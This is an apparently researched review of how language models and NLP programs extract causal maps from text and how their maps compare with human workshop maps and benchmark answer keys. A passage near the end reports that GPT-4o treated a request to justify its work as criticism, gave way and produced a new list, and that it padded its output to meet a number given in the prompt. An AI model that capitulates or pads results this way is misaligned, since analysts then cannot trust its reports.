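The choice of rule changed the results at least as much as the choice between the two futures. The linear rule is flawed here because it let the value for land fall below zero. A negative value multiplied by a negative link is positive, so a severe shortage of land began to raise other factors. The difference between the linear and sigmoid runs can't be attributed to the rule alone, because in the sigmoid runs every factor also carried forward its previous value, while in the linear runs only the drivers did.

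Penn and colleagues trusted only the results that held under both rules. In the first map, bio-based energy, by-products, raw materials, competitiveness and jobs always ranked near the top. Land and knowledge always ranked near the bottom, even though land was highly controversial locally and people in the region considered training important. The researchers did not settle whether the map or the participants' view of the region was wrong. According to *Modelling the evolution of a bio-based economy in the Humber region*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research (REF), the team kept refining the map and presenting new versions to the managers.

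### How far coders agree

Copying an existing causal map is the easiest task. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a second person independently transcribed 37 causal diagrams that researchers had already published. The second person missed 22 of the 879 links and added 5, an F1 of 0.98. Copying errors therefore lower F1 by only about 0.02, and larger differences between people must come from judgement.

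Agreement can also be high when coders mark the wording of causal claims under tight rules. *Persian Causality Corpus (PerCause) and the Causality Detection Benchmark* (2021) reports 94.5% agreement among its coders. Agreement is much lower when coders have to decide whether a sentence is causal at all. The five coders who labelled news reports for *The Causal News Corpus* (2022) had an overall agreement of 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8 and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

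About 55% of the sentences were labelled causal, so two coders guessing at those rates would agree about half the time. An alpha of 0.35 means the coders agreed on roughly two sentences in three. Alpha ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across rounds. One coder accounted for most of the drop in the worst round, where alpha was 0.39 without him.

Judging the strength of a cause is also hard. For *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026), three people read the evidence about pairs of events and rated each possible cause as none, moderate or strong. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.51. Workshop participants do a similar task when they assign weights, but unlike these raters, they usually don't all have the same evidence.

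*Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) reports that when people read an article and judged how likely an event was, they disagreed so much that the researchers discarded their answers. Agreement rose when the researchers also showed people a written chain of explanation for the event. The explanation may have supplied missing background, or people may tend to accept a clear story. If people do tend to accept a clear story, officials who review a language model's causal links along with its reasons could agree with each other and all be wrong.

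### How far experts' maps overlap

The Jaccard index is a simple way to compare two maps. It divides the number of links that appear in both maps by the number that appear in either. If two experts each draw 20 links and share 10, the index is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. If one expert's map is treated as the reference, the other's F1 score is 0.50, so Jaccard and F1 scores can't be compared directly.

The Baltic cod study combined this index with a measure of the maps' overall shape to calculate the distance between every pair of its 33 maps, which came from fishers, tourism representatives, campaigners, managers and scientists. In all five groups, members' maps were on average closer to each other than to outsiders' maps, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. When the researchers generated artificial samples of people, the more mixed samples had more varied maps, with a correlation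 of 0.74. This result partly repeats the first finding, because the researchers generated the artificial maps from the differences between the real groups.

Not everyone finds this pattern. The cod researchers cite Stier and colleagues (2017), who found that experts' maps of a marine food web varied but that the experts' backgrounds did not explain the variation. The cod researchers reply that those experts had to use a ready-made list of factors, which hides some differences. Vasslides and Jensen (2015) compared four groups' maps of a New Jersey estuary and found no significant difference in the average number of categories per map, although two maps of the same size can have no links in common.

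### Can a crowd match the experts?

If people make different errors, pooling their maps should cancel some of those errors. *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2020) tested this on pike fishing in north-western Germany. The researchers collected maps from 218 people (135 anglers, 52 managers of angling clubs and 31 fisheries managers). They averaged the maps of 17 fishery scientists to make a reference.

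The researchers removed every link with a weight below 0.33 and counted how many of the remaining strong links matched, as a share of those in either map:

| Map compared with the scientists' map | Strong links that matched |
|---|---|
| Random maps, averaged | About 30% |
| Each stakeholder group's average | 53% to 63% |
| All 218 people, pooled by group | About 70% |

The pooled map also responded most like the scientists' map across 10,000 random scenarios. An overlap of 70% is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.82.

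The quality of the pooled map depended heavily on how the individual maps were combined. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), the dissertation that reprints the study, gives each method an overall performance score. A plain average of all 218 maps scored 0.36, while averaging within each group and then taking the median of the three groups scored 0.65. Under the plain average, adding more people made the map worse. Aminpour Mohammadabadi's explanation is that people of the same type share the same sources and so make the same mistakes, which a bigger sample reinforces. Anglers were also 62% of the sample, so their views dominated the plain average. The 0.65 score calls for some caution because it was the best of five methods compared on the same data.

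The test was also fairly easy. Participants could add factors, but they all started from the same list, which removed most of the disagreement about what belongs in the map. German anglers have to take a training course that covers some fish ecology, and these anglers were probably keener than most. Any mistake that anglers and scientists shared would also count as a match.

Two later studies had similar results. The dissertation describes a test on striped bass in Massachusetts in which only 32 people drew maps online. Eight experts, who did not know who had made each map, rated the pooled map's structure 65% accurate, compared with 55% for the managers' map, 48% for the recreational fishers' and 43% for the commercial fishers'. *Stakeholder diversity matters* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to bonefish, and mixed groups again did better.

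Schuerkamp and colleagues are more sceptical of pooling. A common method averages a link's weight only over the people who drew it, so one person's mistake can enter the group's map at full strength. Their example is an expert who wrongly believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that the extra food outweighs the benefit. They also argue that maps of social and environmental systems partly express values, so there may be no correct map to approach. This is a fair point about which factors to include, but it is less convincing for individual links. Whether stocking a lake increases the number of pike, for example, is a question of fact.

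### What people get wrong, and what a machine would lose

The Humber map depended on who took part. The eleven participants had one day and did not get to chemicals and food, which might compete with energy for the same raw materials. Penn and colleagues also warn that participants can give too much weight to current controversies and to rare but dramatic recent events.

Knowledge also goes out of date. The pike researchers collected the anglers' maps in 2010 and published the results a decade later, according to their own account, *A long road to shared understanding*. Repeating such an exercise every year would be expensive for a government. The striped bass researchers drew 100 names at random from each of their contact lists and ended up with 32 maps.

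Language models could reduce the cost and the delay, but workshops produce more than maps. The Humber researchers thought the discussion among people who rarely meet was perhaps the most useful result. Stakeholders' beliefs also affect outcomes, because companies and councils act on them. A minister would not learn from an accurate machine-made map that local firms expect to import their crops, and the map would not change those firms' minds.

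Taking part can also make people more willing to accept a decision. The cod researchers expect wider participation to make fisheries policy more legitimate, but only with careful facilitation, since bringing opposing groups together can deepen a conflict. A team that replaces a workshop with a model would need to gain acceptance some other way. Using the model's map as a first draft for a workshop would keep some of that acceptance, although the Humber managers' reluctance to delete links suggests that the draft would strongly influence the final map.

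### The standard for a machine's map

Given these results, a language model's score is better judged against the agreement between human readers than against a perfect 1. Suppose two trained readers extract links from the same report and score an F1 of 0.60 against each other. A model that also scores 0.60 against each of them agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. To make this comparison, researchers have to publish the readers' score against each other, calculated with the same matching rule as the model's score.

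Many tests instead score the model against a single list that the readers agreed on afterwards. Researchers can also score each reader's first attempt against that list. This favours the readers somewhat because they helped to write the list, so a model that gets the same score has probably done slightly better than they did.

Matching one person is still a lower standard than matching a well-pooled group. People with different experience make partly different mistakes, and the pike study suggests that pooling their maps removes some of them. Ten runs of one model share the same training, so they may make similar mistakes, as ten anglers from the same club might.

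## Scored tests of extracting causal links from text

Most tests of text extraction use short passages. A person can write down the correct links for a paragraph in a few minutes, and the researcher then only has to count how many the model finds.

### One paragraph in three steps

Panda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, one paragraph from a newspaper article about ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors. The paragraph is about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce. These spread online, later models learn from them, and so they lead to more false statements. The paragraph also mentions malicious actors and the lack of citations in ChatGPT's answers. The model worked through it in three steps, each with its own instructions:

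1. List every noun and noun phrase, sentence by sentence, and replace each pronoun with the thing it refers to.
2. Keep only the nouns for things that can rise or fall and that the text connects to other such things. "Malicious actors", for example, became "malicious actor activity".
3. Take every pair of these nodes and look for a verb that connects them. If there is one, give the link a sign and a weight based on the verb, and quote the text that supports it.

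The model kept five nodes and drew six links among their 20 ordered pairs. A person who read the same paragraph drew four nodes and five links. All four of the person's nodes were in the model's map, although the person had "ChatGPT citations" where the model had "lack of citations". The model's extra node was the difficulty of telling what is true.

Panda and colleagues describe the link from the lack of citations to the difficulty of telling what is true as negative. It should be positive, because having fewer citations makes the truth harder to tell. The mistake may be in the map or only in their description of it. The quoted sentence does support a link between the two nodes, so a reviewer who checked only the quotation would miss the wrong sign.

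Panda and colleagues warn that without such instructions, models confuse positive and negative links and add links that the text does not contain. They did not count either kind of error with and without the three steps, so their test does not show how much the steps help. The test also used only one paragraph, and a method that worked half the time would have an even chance of passing it.

### Why the same cycle can hide different causes

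The main evidence that the two maps agree is that both settled into the same two-step limit cycle when Panda and colleagues ran them. They compared only the four nodes that the maps share. But two maps can produce the same cycle for different reasons. Here are two invented maps on the same subject, in which each node is either on or off and every link is positive:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
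| Links | Hallucinations→misinformation, hallucinations→confusion, **misinformation→hallucinations** | Hallucinations→misinformation, hallucinations→confusion, **confusion→hallucinations** |
| Start | Hallucinations on | Hallucinations on |
| Step 1 | Misinformation and confusion on | Misinformation and confusion on |
| Step 2 | Hallucinations on | Hallucinations on |
| Same start, with misinformation held off | Everything is off by step 2 | Hallucinations and confusion keep alternating |

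From this starting state, the two maps alternate between the same two states forever. But a regulator who removed false material from the internet would end the problem in map A and have no effect on hallucinations in map B. The weights could also differ without changing the cycle, since an on/off node responds the same way to inputs of 0.1 and 0.9. Matching cycles are therefore weaker evidence than matching links, and a policy team needs the links to be right.

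Panda and colleagues also ran the three steps on the whole article, this time without a human map for comparison. Gemini's map had 15 nodes, and the map from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had 20. The combined map has 24 nodes and 52 links, so the two maps shared only 11 nodes. Gemini's map settled into a four-step cycle in which AI use comes in waves, while the combined map alternated between human knowledge and human understanding. Panda and colleagues think the article implies the waves, but it doesn't mention them, so readers can't check that forecast against the text the way they can check a link.

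### From a map to text and back

Panda and colleagues tested extraction without needing a human reader. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe a finished map in words and then rebuild the map from its own description, so they could check the rebuilt map against the original.

Their largest map covers the causes of depression and has 14 nodes and 180 links, all positive. The model's first description of it was 824 words of stiff, repetitive prose, and the map it rebuilt from this description had 178 links. Because 14 nodes allow only 182 links, a program that linked every node to every other would have done about as well, so this map cannot show whether the model correctly leaves links out.

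The model then rewrote the description as 602 words of more natural prose. The map rebuilt from it had only 89 links, 27 of them negative because three nodes had turned into their opposites, as when "loss of appetite" became "appetite". Turning those nodes back cut the total error in the weights from 78.4 to 41.2, compared with 14.6 for the stiff text. Most of the strong links survived, and the missing links were mainly weak.

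The test does not show whether the links disappeared when the model rewrote the text or when it read the text back. It probably also overstates the model's accuracy, since Gemini was reading its own writing. Still, policy reports are more like the natural version than the stiff one, and policy writers also leave out minor causes to keep the prose readable.

A map of the tissue changes in coeliac disease is a fairer test of whether a model avoids adding false links, because only 28 of its 56 possible links exist. Each version of the text gave 26 links. Panda and colleagues do not report precision or recall, so it is unclear from this count how many were correct.

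### Passages about invented things

*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on passages about things that do not exist. With a passage about a familiar subject, such as rain and harvests, a model might answer correctly without using the text. The researchers built the tests for sd-ai, free software that connects language models to programs for system dynamics, the field that uses causal loop diagrams.

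Schoenberg and colleagues test what they call causal translation, the task of recovering a causal map from text. Their program takes nouns from a list of 56 nonsense words and puts them into a fixed sentence pattern, such as "The more blorps there are, the fewer tanvils there are." (These two words are only illustrations.) The program chooses the links before it writes the sentences, so each test has exactly one correct map. Four of the 24 tests contain a single sentence, 14 contain one feedback loop, and six contain two to five overlapping loops.

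Conformance, the other skill they tested, is the ability to follow instructions about the map. The model has to explain either the American Revolutionary War or road rage, and the instructions might require at least ten variables, no more than four feedback loops, or a variable called "Driver Stress". None of the 18 tests checks whether the links are right, so a map in which taxation reduced the colonists' anger could pass.

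Schoenberg and colleagues tested 11 models, including these:

| Model | Causal translation (24 tests) | Conformance (18 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 100% | 83% |
| o1 | 100% | 72% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 72% |

GPT-4o found every link and added no false ones. All 14 of its failures were sign errors involving sentences of the form "the fewer blorps there are, the fewer tanvils there are". Both quantities fall together, so the link is positive, but the model marked it negative. This error would be easy to miss in a real map because the factors and the arrows between them would be correct.

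These figures are pass rates, so they can't be compared with F1 scores. A model fails a test if it gets a single link wrong, and the tests with five loops have up to 22 links. A model that got 97% of links right would pass a 22-link test only about half the time. *Appendix 1*, the log of failures, includes one test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave five links the wrong sign, which counted as one failure.

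### The BEAMS tests and newer models

The University at Buffalo launched the BEAMS initiative in 2025 to develop these tests further. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) describes a set of 53 tests for tools that draw causal loop diagrams. The set keeps the 24 translation tests and the 18 conformance tests and adds two new kinds. In eight tests, the model receives an existing map of nonsense words and has to add new links without changing the old ones. In the other three, it reads a short background text on a real subject, such as a pandemic, and has to include every factor and link that experts consider essential. Including others doesn't lower its score.

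*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used the same 53 tests to compare cloud models, which run on a company's servers, with open models run on a single powerful desktop computer. The comparison matters to any department that cannot send its documents to an outside company. The table shows how many tests some of the models passed. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM are the local models.

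| Model | Translation (24) | Adding to a map (8) | Real subjects (3) | Conformance (18) | All 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 81% |
| o4-mini | 23 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 77% |
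| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 70% |
| GLM-5 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 60% |

Leitch gives a range of 77% to 89% for cloud models, which leaves out o4-mini at 75%. The best local model, Kimi K2.5, reached 77%, but Leitch tried several settings for each local model and reported the best, which favours them somewhat. Leitch also calculates that a department could reach 91% by using the best local model for each kind of test, but notes that this is an upper limit because it depends on seeing the results before choosing the models.

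Four cloud models appear in both studies with identical scores in every category, so Leitch's cloud results add little independent evidence. Leitch describes the translation passages as covering ecology, economics and public health, whereas Metcalf and Schoenberg describe passages made of nonsense words. Since the numbers of tests and the scores match, both descriptions almost certainly refer to the same passages, and the high scores are not evidence of how well the models handle real texts.

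The models failed most often in three situations. One was adding to an existing map, where the local models tended to drop old links and invent new ones that created a loop. Almost no local model succeeded once the existing map had four or more links. A team building a map chapter by chapter would face this problem repeatedly. Even a model that succeeded seven times in eight, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, would have only about a one in four chance of getting through ten chapters without a mistake, if every chapter were equally hard.

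When the instructions set a maximum number of links, local models exceeded it in 49% of cases and cloud models in 33%. A few extra links in a policy map may be harmless or may change the forecast, depending on where they fall.

Scores were lowest on real subjects. The seven models that Metcalf and Schoenberg tested passed 4 times out of a possible 21. This is weak evidence because there were only three questions, and a model that could answer half of all such questions would still have an even chance of passing at most one of them. A map also fails if it misses any essential link, even if it is nearly complete.

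Some failures came from the software around the model. Leitch found that DeepSeek R1 returned an empty map for every translation passage when given long instructions, because it was copying an example of how to answer when a text contains no causal links. It worked correctly with shorter instructions. A team unaware of this could wrongly conclude that a report made no causal claims.

Metcalf and Schoenberg presented the same scores at a conference in July 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. Those models may not score much higher on these tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, passed two more tests than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both already had full marks on translation. The nonsense passages no longer separate the best models.

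### When people do the reading first

Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to give the model a detailed description of the system, including its main variables and the feedback loops they suspect. The model's task is then to organise material someone has already worked out, which models do well.

Kumar, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on a case from Singapore's health system in *Exploring the use of Large Language Models with Chain-of-thought Prompting*. Stakeholders discussed the problem, and experienced modellers checked and interpreted the transcripts, then rewrote them as the simplest possible description of the system. The language model listed the variables, and the modellers corrected the list. After seeing two worked examples, the language model then listed the links and their signs. The researchers scored its output against the modellers' own map.

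GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored an F1 of 1.00. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.98 because it missed one link out of about 30 to 40, judging by its recall of 0.97. The full map had six balancing loops, which counteract change, and six reinforcing loops, which amplify it. The missing link was part of every balancing loop, so DeepSeek's map had only the reinforcing ones. An analyst using it would have seen a system with nothing to counteract change.

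The results were very different when GPT-4o worked from uncondensed stories. *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling* (Botello, Llinas and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three stories from a system dynamics textbook. Each illustrates a common pattern, such as "fixes that fail", in which a business borrows to cover a cash shortage and the repayments later make it worse. The study matched the model's links to the textbook's by similarity of meaning, so the wording could differ.

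| Pattern in the story | F1 for factors, plain instructions | F1 for links, plain instructions | F1 for links, guided instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes that fail | 0.55 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Limits to success | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The guided instructions broke the task into steps and described the structure of each pattern, so they revealed part of the answer. Even with this help, the model's links matched the textbook's well in only one story. With plain instructions, the model found exactly the right factors in the tragedy of the commons but scored only 0.17 on the links.

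The two studies used different texts, instructions and matching rules, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of condensing the text. But GPT-4o scored perfectly in one and often poorly in the other, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the work Kumar and colleagues gave to people. The modellers decided what belonged in the map, dropped the rest of the conversation and gave each factor one name. The model then had to copy links from a text that stated them plainly.

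This is a sensible way to use a language model, and it keeps the stakeholders involved, which was one of the aims. However, it saves less time than you might expect from the F1 score of 1.00, because the modellers still had to read and interpret everything. A department that gave the model raw consultation responses would be skipping the steps that made that score possible.

### Scoring maps that use different words

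Two people can draw equivalent maps without using any of the same words, so an exact comparison of names would score their agreement at zero. Berijanian, Dork and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem for fuzzy cognitive maps in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*. One of their passages describes large numbers of blue mussels growing on offshore wind turbines, and the reference answer is a positive link from "turbine structures" to "blue mussels". Exact matching would give a model no credit for linking "turbines" to "mussel populations", which means the same thing, or for giving the right names with the wrong sign.

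Their measure compares the wording of the causes and the effects, using a standard formula for text similarity, and accepts a match above a set threshold. A link with matching names and the right sign is a true positive (TP), and one with matching names and the wrong sign is a partial positive (PP). A proposed link that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and a reference link that nothing matches is a false negative (FN). The score is:

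soft F1 = (2 × TP + PP) ÷ (2 × TP + PP + FP + FN)

Suppose a model proposes eight links, six match a reference list of ten, and one of the six has the wrong sign. The score is (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1 + 2 + 4) = 0.65. If the model had left that link out, it would have scored 0.59, so a wrong sign scores higher than a missing link. That is reasonable for a first draft that a person will correct, but risky for a map that someone will run. In the road example, giving the direct link from capacity to congestion the wrong sign did more damage than leaving it out.

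To see whether the scores agreed with human judgement, Berijanian and colleagues collected several versions of the links for each of 20 passages, some by people and some by small open models. They compared the versions two at a time, chose the better one, and turned these choices into a ranking with the Elo system that chess players use. They then compared it with the ranking from each measure, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

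| Measure | Average correlation with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Plain F1, exact match | 0.02 |
| Similar wording accepted, no partial credit | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Similar wording accepted, partial credit for a wrong sign | 0.33 to 0.42 |

Plain F1 was almost unrelated to what the readers preferred. The best soft measure matched their preferences much better but still missed much of them. The readers were the researchers themselves, although none of them rated their own work, and the models were far weaker than current ones. But scoring against one person's list is a problem whatever the model, because readers sometimes preferred a model's links to those written by people, and such a score would have counted those links as errors.

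Wording can also hide agreement in newer tests. In one of Botello and colleagues' runs on the borrowing story, the model called a factor "cash availability" where the textbook has "cash shortage". This reversed the signs of the links to it, and only a quarter of the textbook's links matched. The F1 was 0.14, yet the researchers gave the map full marks for its logic when they read it themselves. They had also devised a score that compares the number of reinforcing and balancing loops in the two maps, and the same map scored a perfect 1.00. But the loop score does not check what is in the loops, so any map with one loop of each kind would get full marks for this story.

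None of these scores alone can show that a map is usable. The most reliable approach is for a person to match the factors first, including any that are opposites, and then score the links and their signs separately. This takes time but is feasible for maps of 20 factors.

### What short, clear texts leave out

Every sentence in the nonsense passages that mentions two things together says that one causes the other. Real reports contain many sentences that don't make this clear. "Areas with more wardens had fewer complaints" might be a causal claim or only a description, and trained coders often disagree about such sentences, as they did for the *Causal News Corpus*. A fixed sentence pattern removes the judgement that people find hardest, so a perfect score on causal translation does not show that a model can judge these sentences correctly.

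Writers also leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in. Leitch found that all the models struggled with one translation test in which a cause works through a middle factor that the passage does not name. Similarly, a report that says insulation grants reduced hospital admissions may leave the reader to infer that the grants made homes warmer. A model that adds warmer homes to its map may lose points for including a factor that is not in the text, but without that factor the map doesn't explain how the grants work.

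Botello and colleagues' prompts were also short, averaging 1,768 tokens, or somewhat more than a thousand words, including the instructions. Comparisons on full policy papers are a separate and harder test. A government evaluation can run to a hundred pages, and an annex may qualify claims made in the summary. Panda and colleagues suggest splitting a long document into chunks, drawing a map of each and averaging the maps. This keeps models from dropping old links as they add new ones, but someone then has to match the factor names across chunks.

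A perfect score in any of these tests would show only that the model had copied its source correctly. The nonsense passages cannot be true or false. In the Singapore case, the answer key was a map the modellers built with their stakeholders, so an F1 of 1.00 means the model reproduced the group's beliefs, including any mistaken ones.

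## Machine-made maps compared with human maps on real policy documents

Policy documents are longer and less tidy than the passages in the scored tests, and a white paper has no single correct map. Most researchers who have tested machines on policy documents have therefore compared the machine's map with one that people made on the same subject. Few researchers have done this, nearly all of them used models that are now out of date, and they disagree about what counts as success.

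### Policy documents and an early model

In *Generative AI for Systems Thinking*, Giabbanelli and Witkowicz (2024) built a program that combined GPT-3.5 with twelve filters. They ran it on several policy documents covering two topics and compared the results with human-made maps of the same topics.

The program found the relevant factors accurately but sometimes reversed the direction of an arrow. It also had difficulty identifying the type of causal relationship. Giabbanelli and Witkowicz attribute this to the model's poor handling of the order of events. For example, in the invented sentence "The council added a night bus after residents complained about taxi fares," the complaints led to the bus, but the bus comes first, so a program that follows word order gets the link backwards.

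Giabbanelli and Witkowicz say the model reversed arrows "occasionally", but White and Barbrook-Johnson, citing the same paper, call its directions "largely inaccurate". An analyst can correct a few reversed arrows by hand, but if most are wrong, the map is useless for forecasting. In the road map, reversing the link from capacity to traffic tripled the forecast reduction in congestion.

The machine's maps only partly resembled the human ones, perhaps because the model missed links or because people drew on knowledge not in the documents. The supporting files for *Generative AI for Systems Thinking* date from June 2023, so the test is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o later found every link in the nonsense passages, and reversed arrows are probably much rarer today, at least where the text is plain.

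### A map of research on cleaner electricity

Researchers publish far more on most policy problems than any workshop could read. To draw on that literature, Fu and Barbrook-Johnson (2025) built a map from journal papers on policies for cutting carbon emissions from electricity generation, then compared it with one that people drew in a related exercise. Their paper is titled *Using NLP to create preliminary causal system maps*, and its 2026 version is titled *Transforming literature into causal system maps*.

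Their program did not use a chatbot. It worked roughly as follows:

1. People marked the causes and effects in a sample of sentences, and the program learned from these examples.
2. The program read each causal sentence with ClimateBERT, a small language model trained on text about climate, which can analyse text but not write it. It marked the words that name the cause and then the words that name the effect.
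3. It compared the names of the factors by meaning and by spelling, and merged those that were similar enough.
4. The merged pairs became the nodes and links of the map.

The training examples used in step 1 affected which links the program found. According to one sentence, neglect of market rules makes it hard to balance new generating capacity against growth in demand. After training on a public collection of sentences, the program found one link, from "the overlooking" to growth in demand. After training on the researchers' own examples, it found two, from the neglect of market rules to new capacity and to growth in demand. The second answer is more complete but still wrong, because in the sentence neglect upsets the balance between the two and doesn't cause either.

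Most of the individual links made sense, the factors were familiar, and an analyst could trace each link to the paper it came from, but the map's overall structure had problems.

### A shape that follows the literature

Fu and Barbrook-Johnson concluded that the structure of their map mirrored attention in the literature and not real causal patterns. The link counts for some of the best-connected nodes show how this happens:

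| Node | Links in | Links out |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 3 | 44 |
| Emissions trading scheme | 5 | 24 |
| Renewable energy's market share | 12 | 11 |
| Electricity price | 12 | 8 |
| Carbon emissions | 44 | 3 |

Analysts often look for promising places to intervene by finding the nodes with many outgoing links. Here they would choose the carbon tax. But a carbon tax is easy to put into an economic model, and many researchers have done so, each adding a few more effects. A policy that few people have modelled, such as faster planning permission for power lines, would have few links even if it mattered more.

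The count of 44 is therefore a poor measure of how powerful a carbon tax is. The Humber researchers warned of a similar bias in workshops, where participants overrate current controversies. But participants can argue about whether a factor belongs on the map, while a program that adds up published claims includes no such debate.

### Too many direct links

The map also had too many links that ran straight from a policy to an outcome, skipping the steps in between. Many papers report only the overall effect, for example that a tax of a certain size cuts emissions by a certain amount. In a fuller chain, the tax might raise the cost of burning coal, so that coal plants run for fewer hours and emissions fall.

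The missing steps are often what officials need most. If long-term contracts guarantee that coal plants can pass the tax on to customers, the plants keep running and the tax doesn't reduce their emissions. An analyst could see this risk on a map that includes the middle steps, but not on one with a single arrow from tax to emissions.

Short links can also distort a forecast. Suppose one paper supplies the chain, with a link of −0.6 from the tax to coal generation and a link of +0.8 from coal generation to emissions. If the analyst holds the tax at 1 and uses tanh with λ = 1, emissions settle near −0.41. If another paper reports the same effect as a single link of −0.4 from the tax to emissions, and the analyst adds that link to the map, emissions settle near −0.68. The forecast fall is two thirds larger because the map counts the same effect twice.

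Merging names also combined opposites into single nodes. "GDP" absorbed both "GDP loss" and "economic growth", and "power systems stability" absorbed "power system instability". If one paper says that a tax causes GDP losses and another says that it promotes growth, both claims become a link from the tax to GDP, and the disagreement is lost unless someone records the sign of each claim before merging.

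### Would a current model do better?

A current language model would probably avoid some of these errors. It could be told to split the sentence about market rules correctly, to give "instability" the opposite sign from "stability", and to read whole papers at a time. These results came from a program that could only mark words in a sentence, so they are a poor guide to how well today's models read.

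The two faults in the map's shape come in large part from the papers themselves. A model that copied every causal claim perfectly would still find dozens about carbon taxes and few about planning permission. It might make the imbalance worse by finding claims that the older program missed. An analyst could ask the model to fill in the middle steps, but it would then answer from its training, and the new links would lack this method's main advantage, that each link can be traced to a paper.

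The map that people drew had a clearer structure and purpose. Participants usually know what question they want to answer and leave out anything irrelevant. Fu and Barbrook-Johnson found that their own method also required many subjective decisions, such as which documents to include and which sections to read. The choice of section matters because a paper's introduction mostly repeats other people's claims, while its results section reports what the researchers found. Fu and Barbrook-Johnson advise analysts to settle the map's purpose first, and they think purely exploratory maps made with their method are likely to be flawed. Their advice seems right, and it still applies with newer models.

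### One paper on electric cars

White and Barbrook-Johnson wanted a method that policy analysts could use in an ordinary chat window. They worked with GPT-4o, mostly in the summer of 2024, on four academic papers about decarbonisation in Britain and China. To see whether the method worked in other fields, they added a paper on restorative justice, a parliamentary briefing on housing payments and a government plan for reusing medical equipment. They chose documents published in or after September 2024 to make it less likely that the model had been trained on them.

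Uploading four papers at once gave poor results, so most of the testing used a single paper on the spread of electric vehicles in Britain. A plain request for causes and effects returned four causes and eight effects, without showing which cause led to which effect. The researchers then added one technique at a time to the prompt and tried each version three times, twice in one chat and once in a new one. They kept a technique if the list of cause-and-effect pairs became longer or looked better.

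| Change | Effect on the list |
|---|---|
| Uploading plain text instead of a PDF | Often twice as many pairs |
| Telling the model to expect about 50 pairs | About 50 or more, where it had stopped near 25 |
| Telling it to expect 75 | About 30% fewer pairs than with 50 |
| Asking for the source text of each pair | Fewer pairs, sometimes half as many |

The number of links in the map thus depended heavily on the prompt. If the model stops at 25 pairs or at 50 depending on a number in the prompt, readers can't use either figure to judge how many causal claims the paper contains. The model sometimes treated the number as a quota and produced an extra list to reach it. White and Barbrook-Johnson thought the pairs in these extra lists were generally acceptable, but a quota can easily lead a model to invent links.

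Finding more pairs also doesn't necessarily mean the pairs are better. The researchers had no reference list made by people, so they could not calculate precision or recall, and three tries are too few to separate a useful technique from ordinary variation between runs. They also acknowledge that they added the techniques in one fixed order, and that a different order might have led to a different final prompt.

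Asking for source text shortened the list but was still worthwhile, because every remaining pair came with a passage that supported it. It isn't clear whether the missing pairs lacked support or the model dropped them anyway. GPT-4o also shortened some passages. In one case it reduced a description of a study to one sentence that kept the conclusion but left out how the study reached it. Someone searching the document for that exact sentence would not find it.

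When the researchers asked the model to justify its list, it tended to treat the request as criticism, agree with it and produce a new list instead of an explanation. When they reused their finished prompt on other documents, factors from the electric vehicle paper sometimes appeared in the results, so some of the links did not come from the document that the analyst had supplied. The researchers suspect that the model had come to associate the prompt with that paper, and they advise readers to write their own prompts. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asks for factors "relating to decarbonisation policy".

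### From 109 labels to 85

The researchers got 109 factor labels from the electric vehicle paper. They removed five that were wrong and 19 that duplicated others, more than a fifth of the total, which left 85 nodes and 83 links. The model had given the same factor different names, such as "Higher aggregate consumption of petroleum fuel" and "Increase in UK petrol consumption". Deleting identical entries in a spreadsheet doesn't catch such duplicates, so a person has to spot them.

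The five errors do not measure the model's accuracy, because they are the ones the researchers noticed in the list, and the list cannot show which links the model missed.

Joining the map's 85 nodes into a single network would take at least 84 links. It has only 83, so it must consist of at least two separate pieces. In the map, a policy in one piece cannot affect an outcome in another, however plausible the connection is. The merged labels may still be too specific, or the paper may never connect some of the topics it discusses. In either case, an analyst would have to add links before running scenarios on the whole map.

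The signs on the links also need work. In a pair such as "Decrease in pump prices" and "Increase in UK petrol consumption", each label includes the direction of change. Once the analyst shortens the labels to "pump prices" and "petrol consumption", the link needs a minus sign. The spreadsheet that White and Barbrook-Johnson prepare for their mapping software has columns for where each link starts and ends, but none for its sign.

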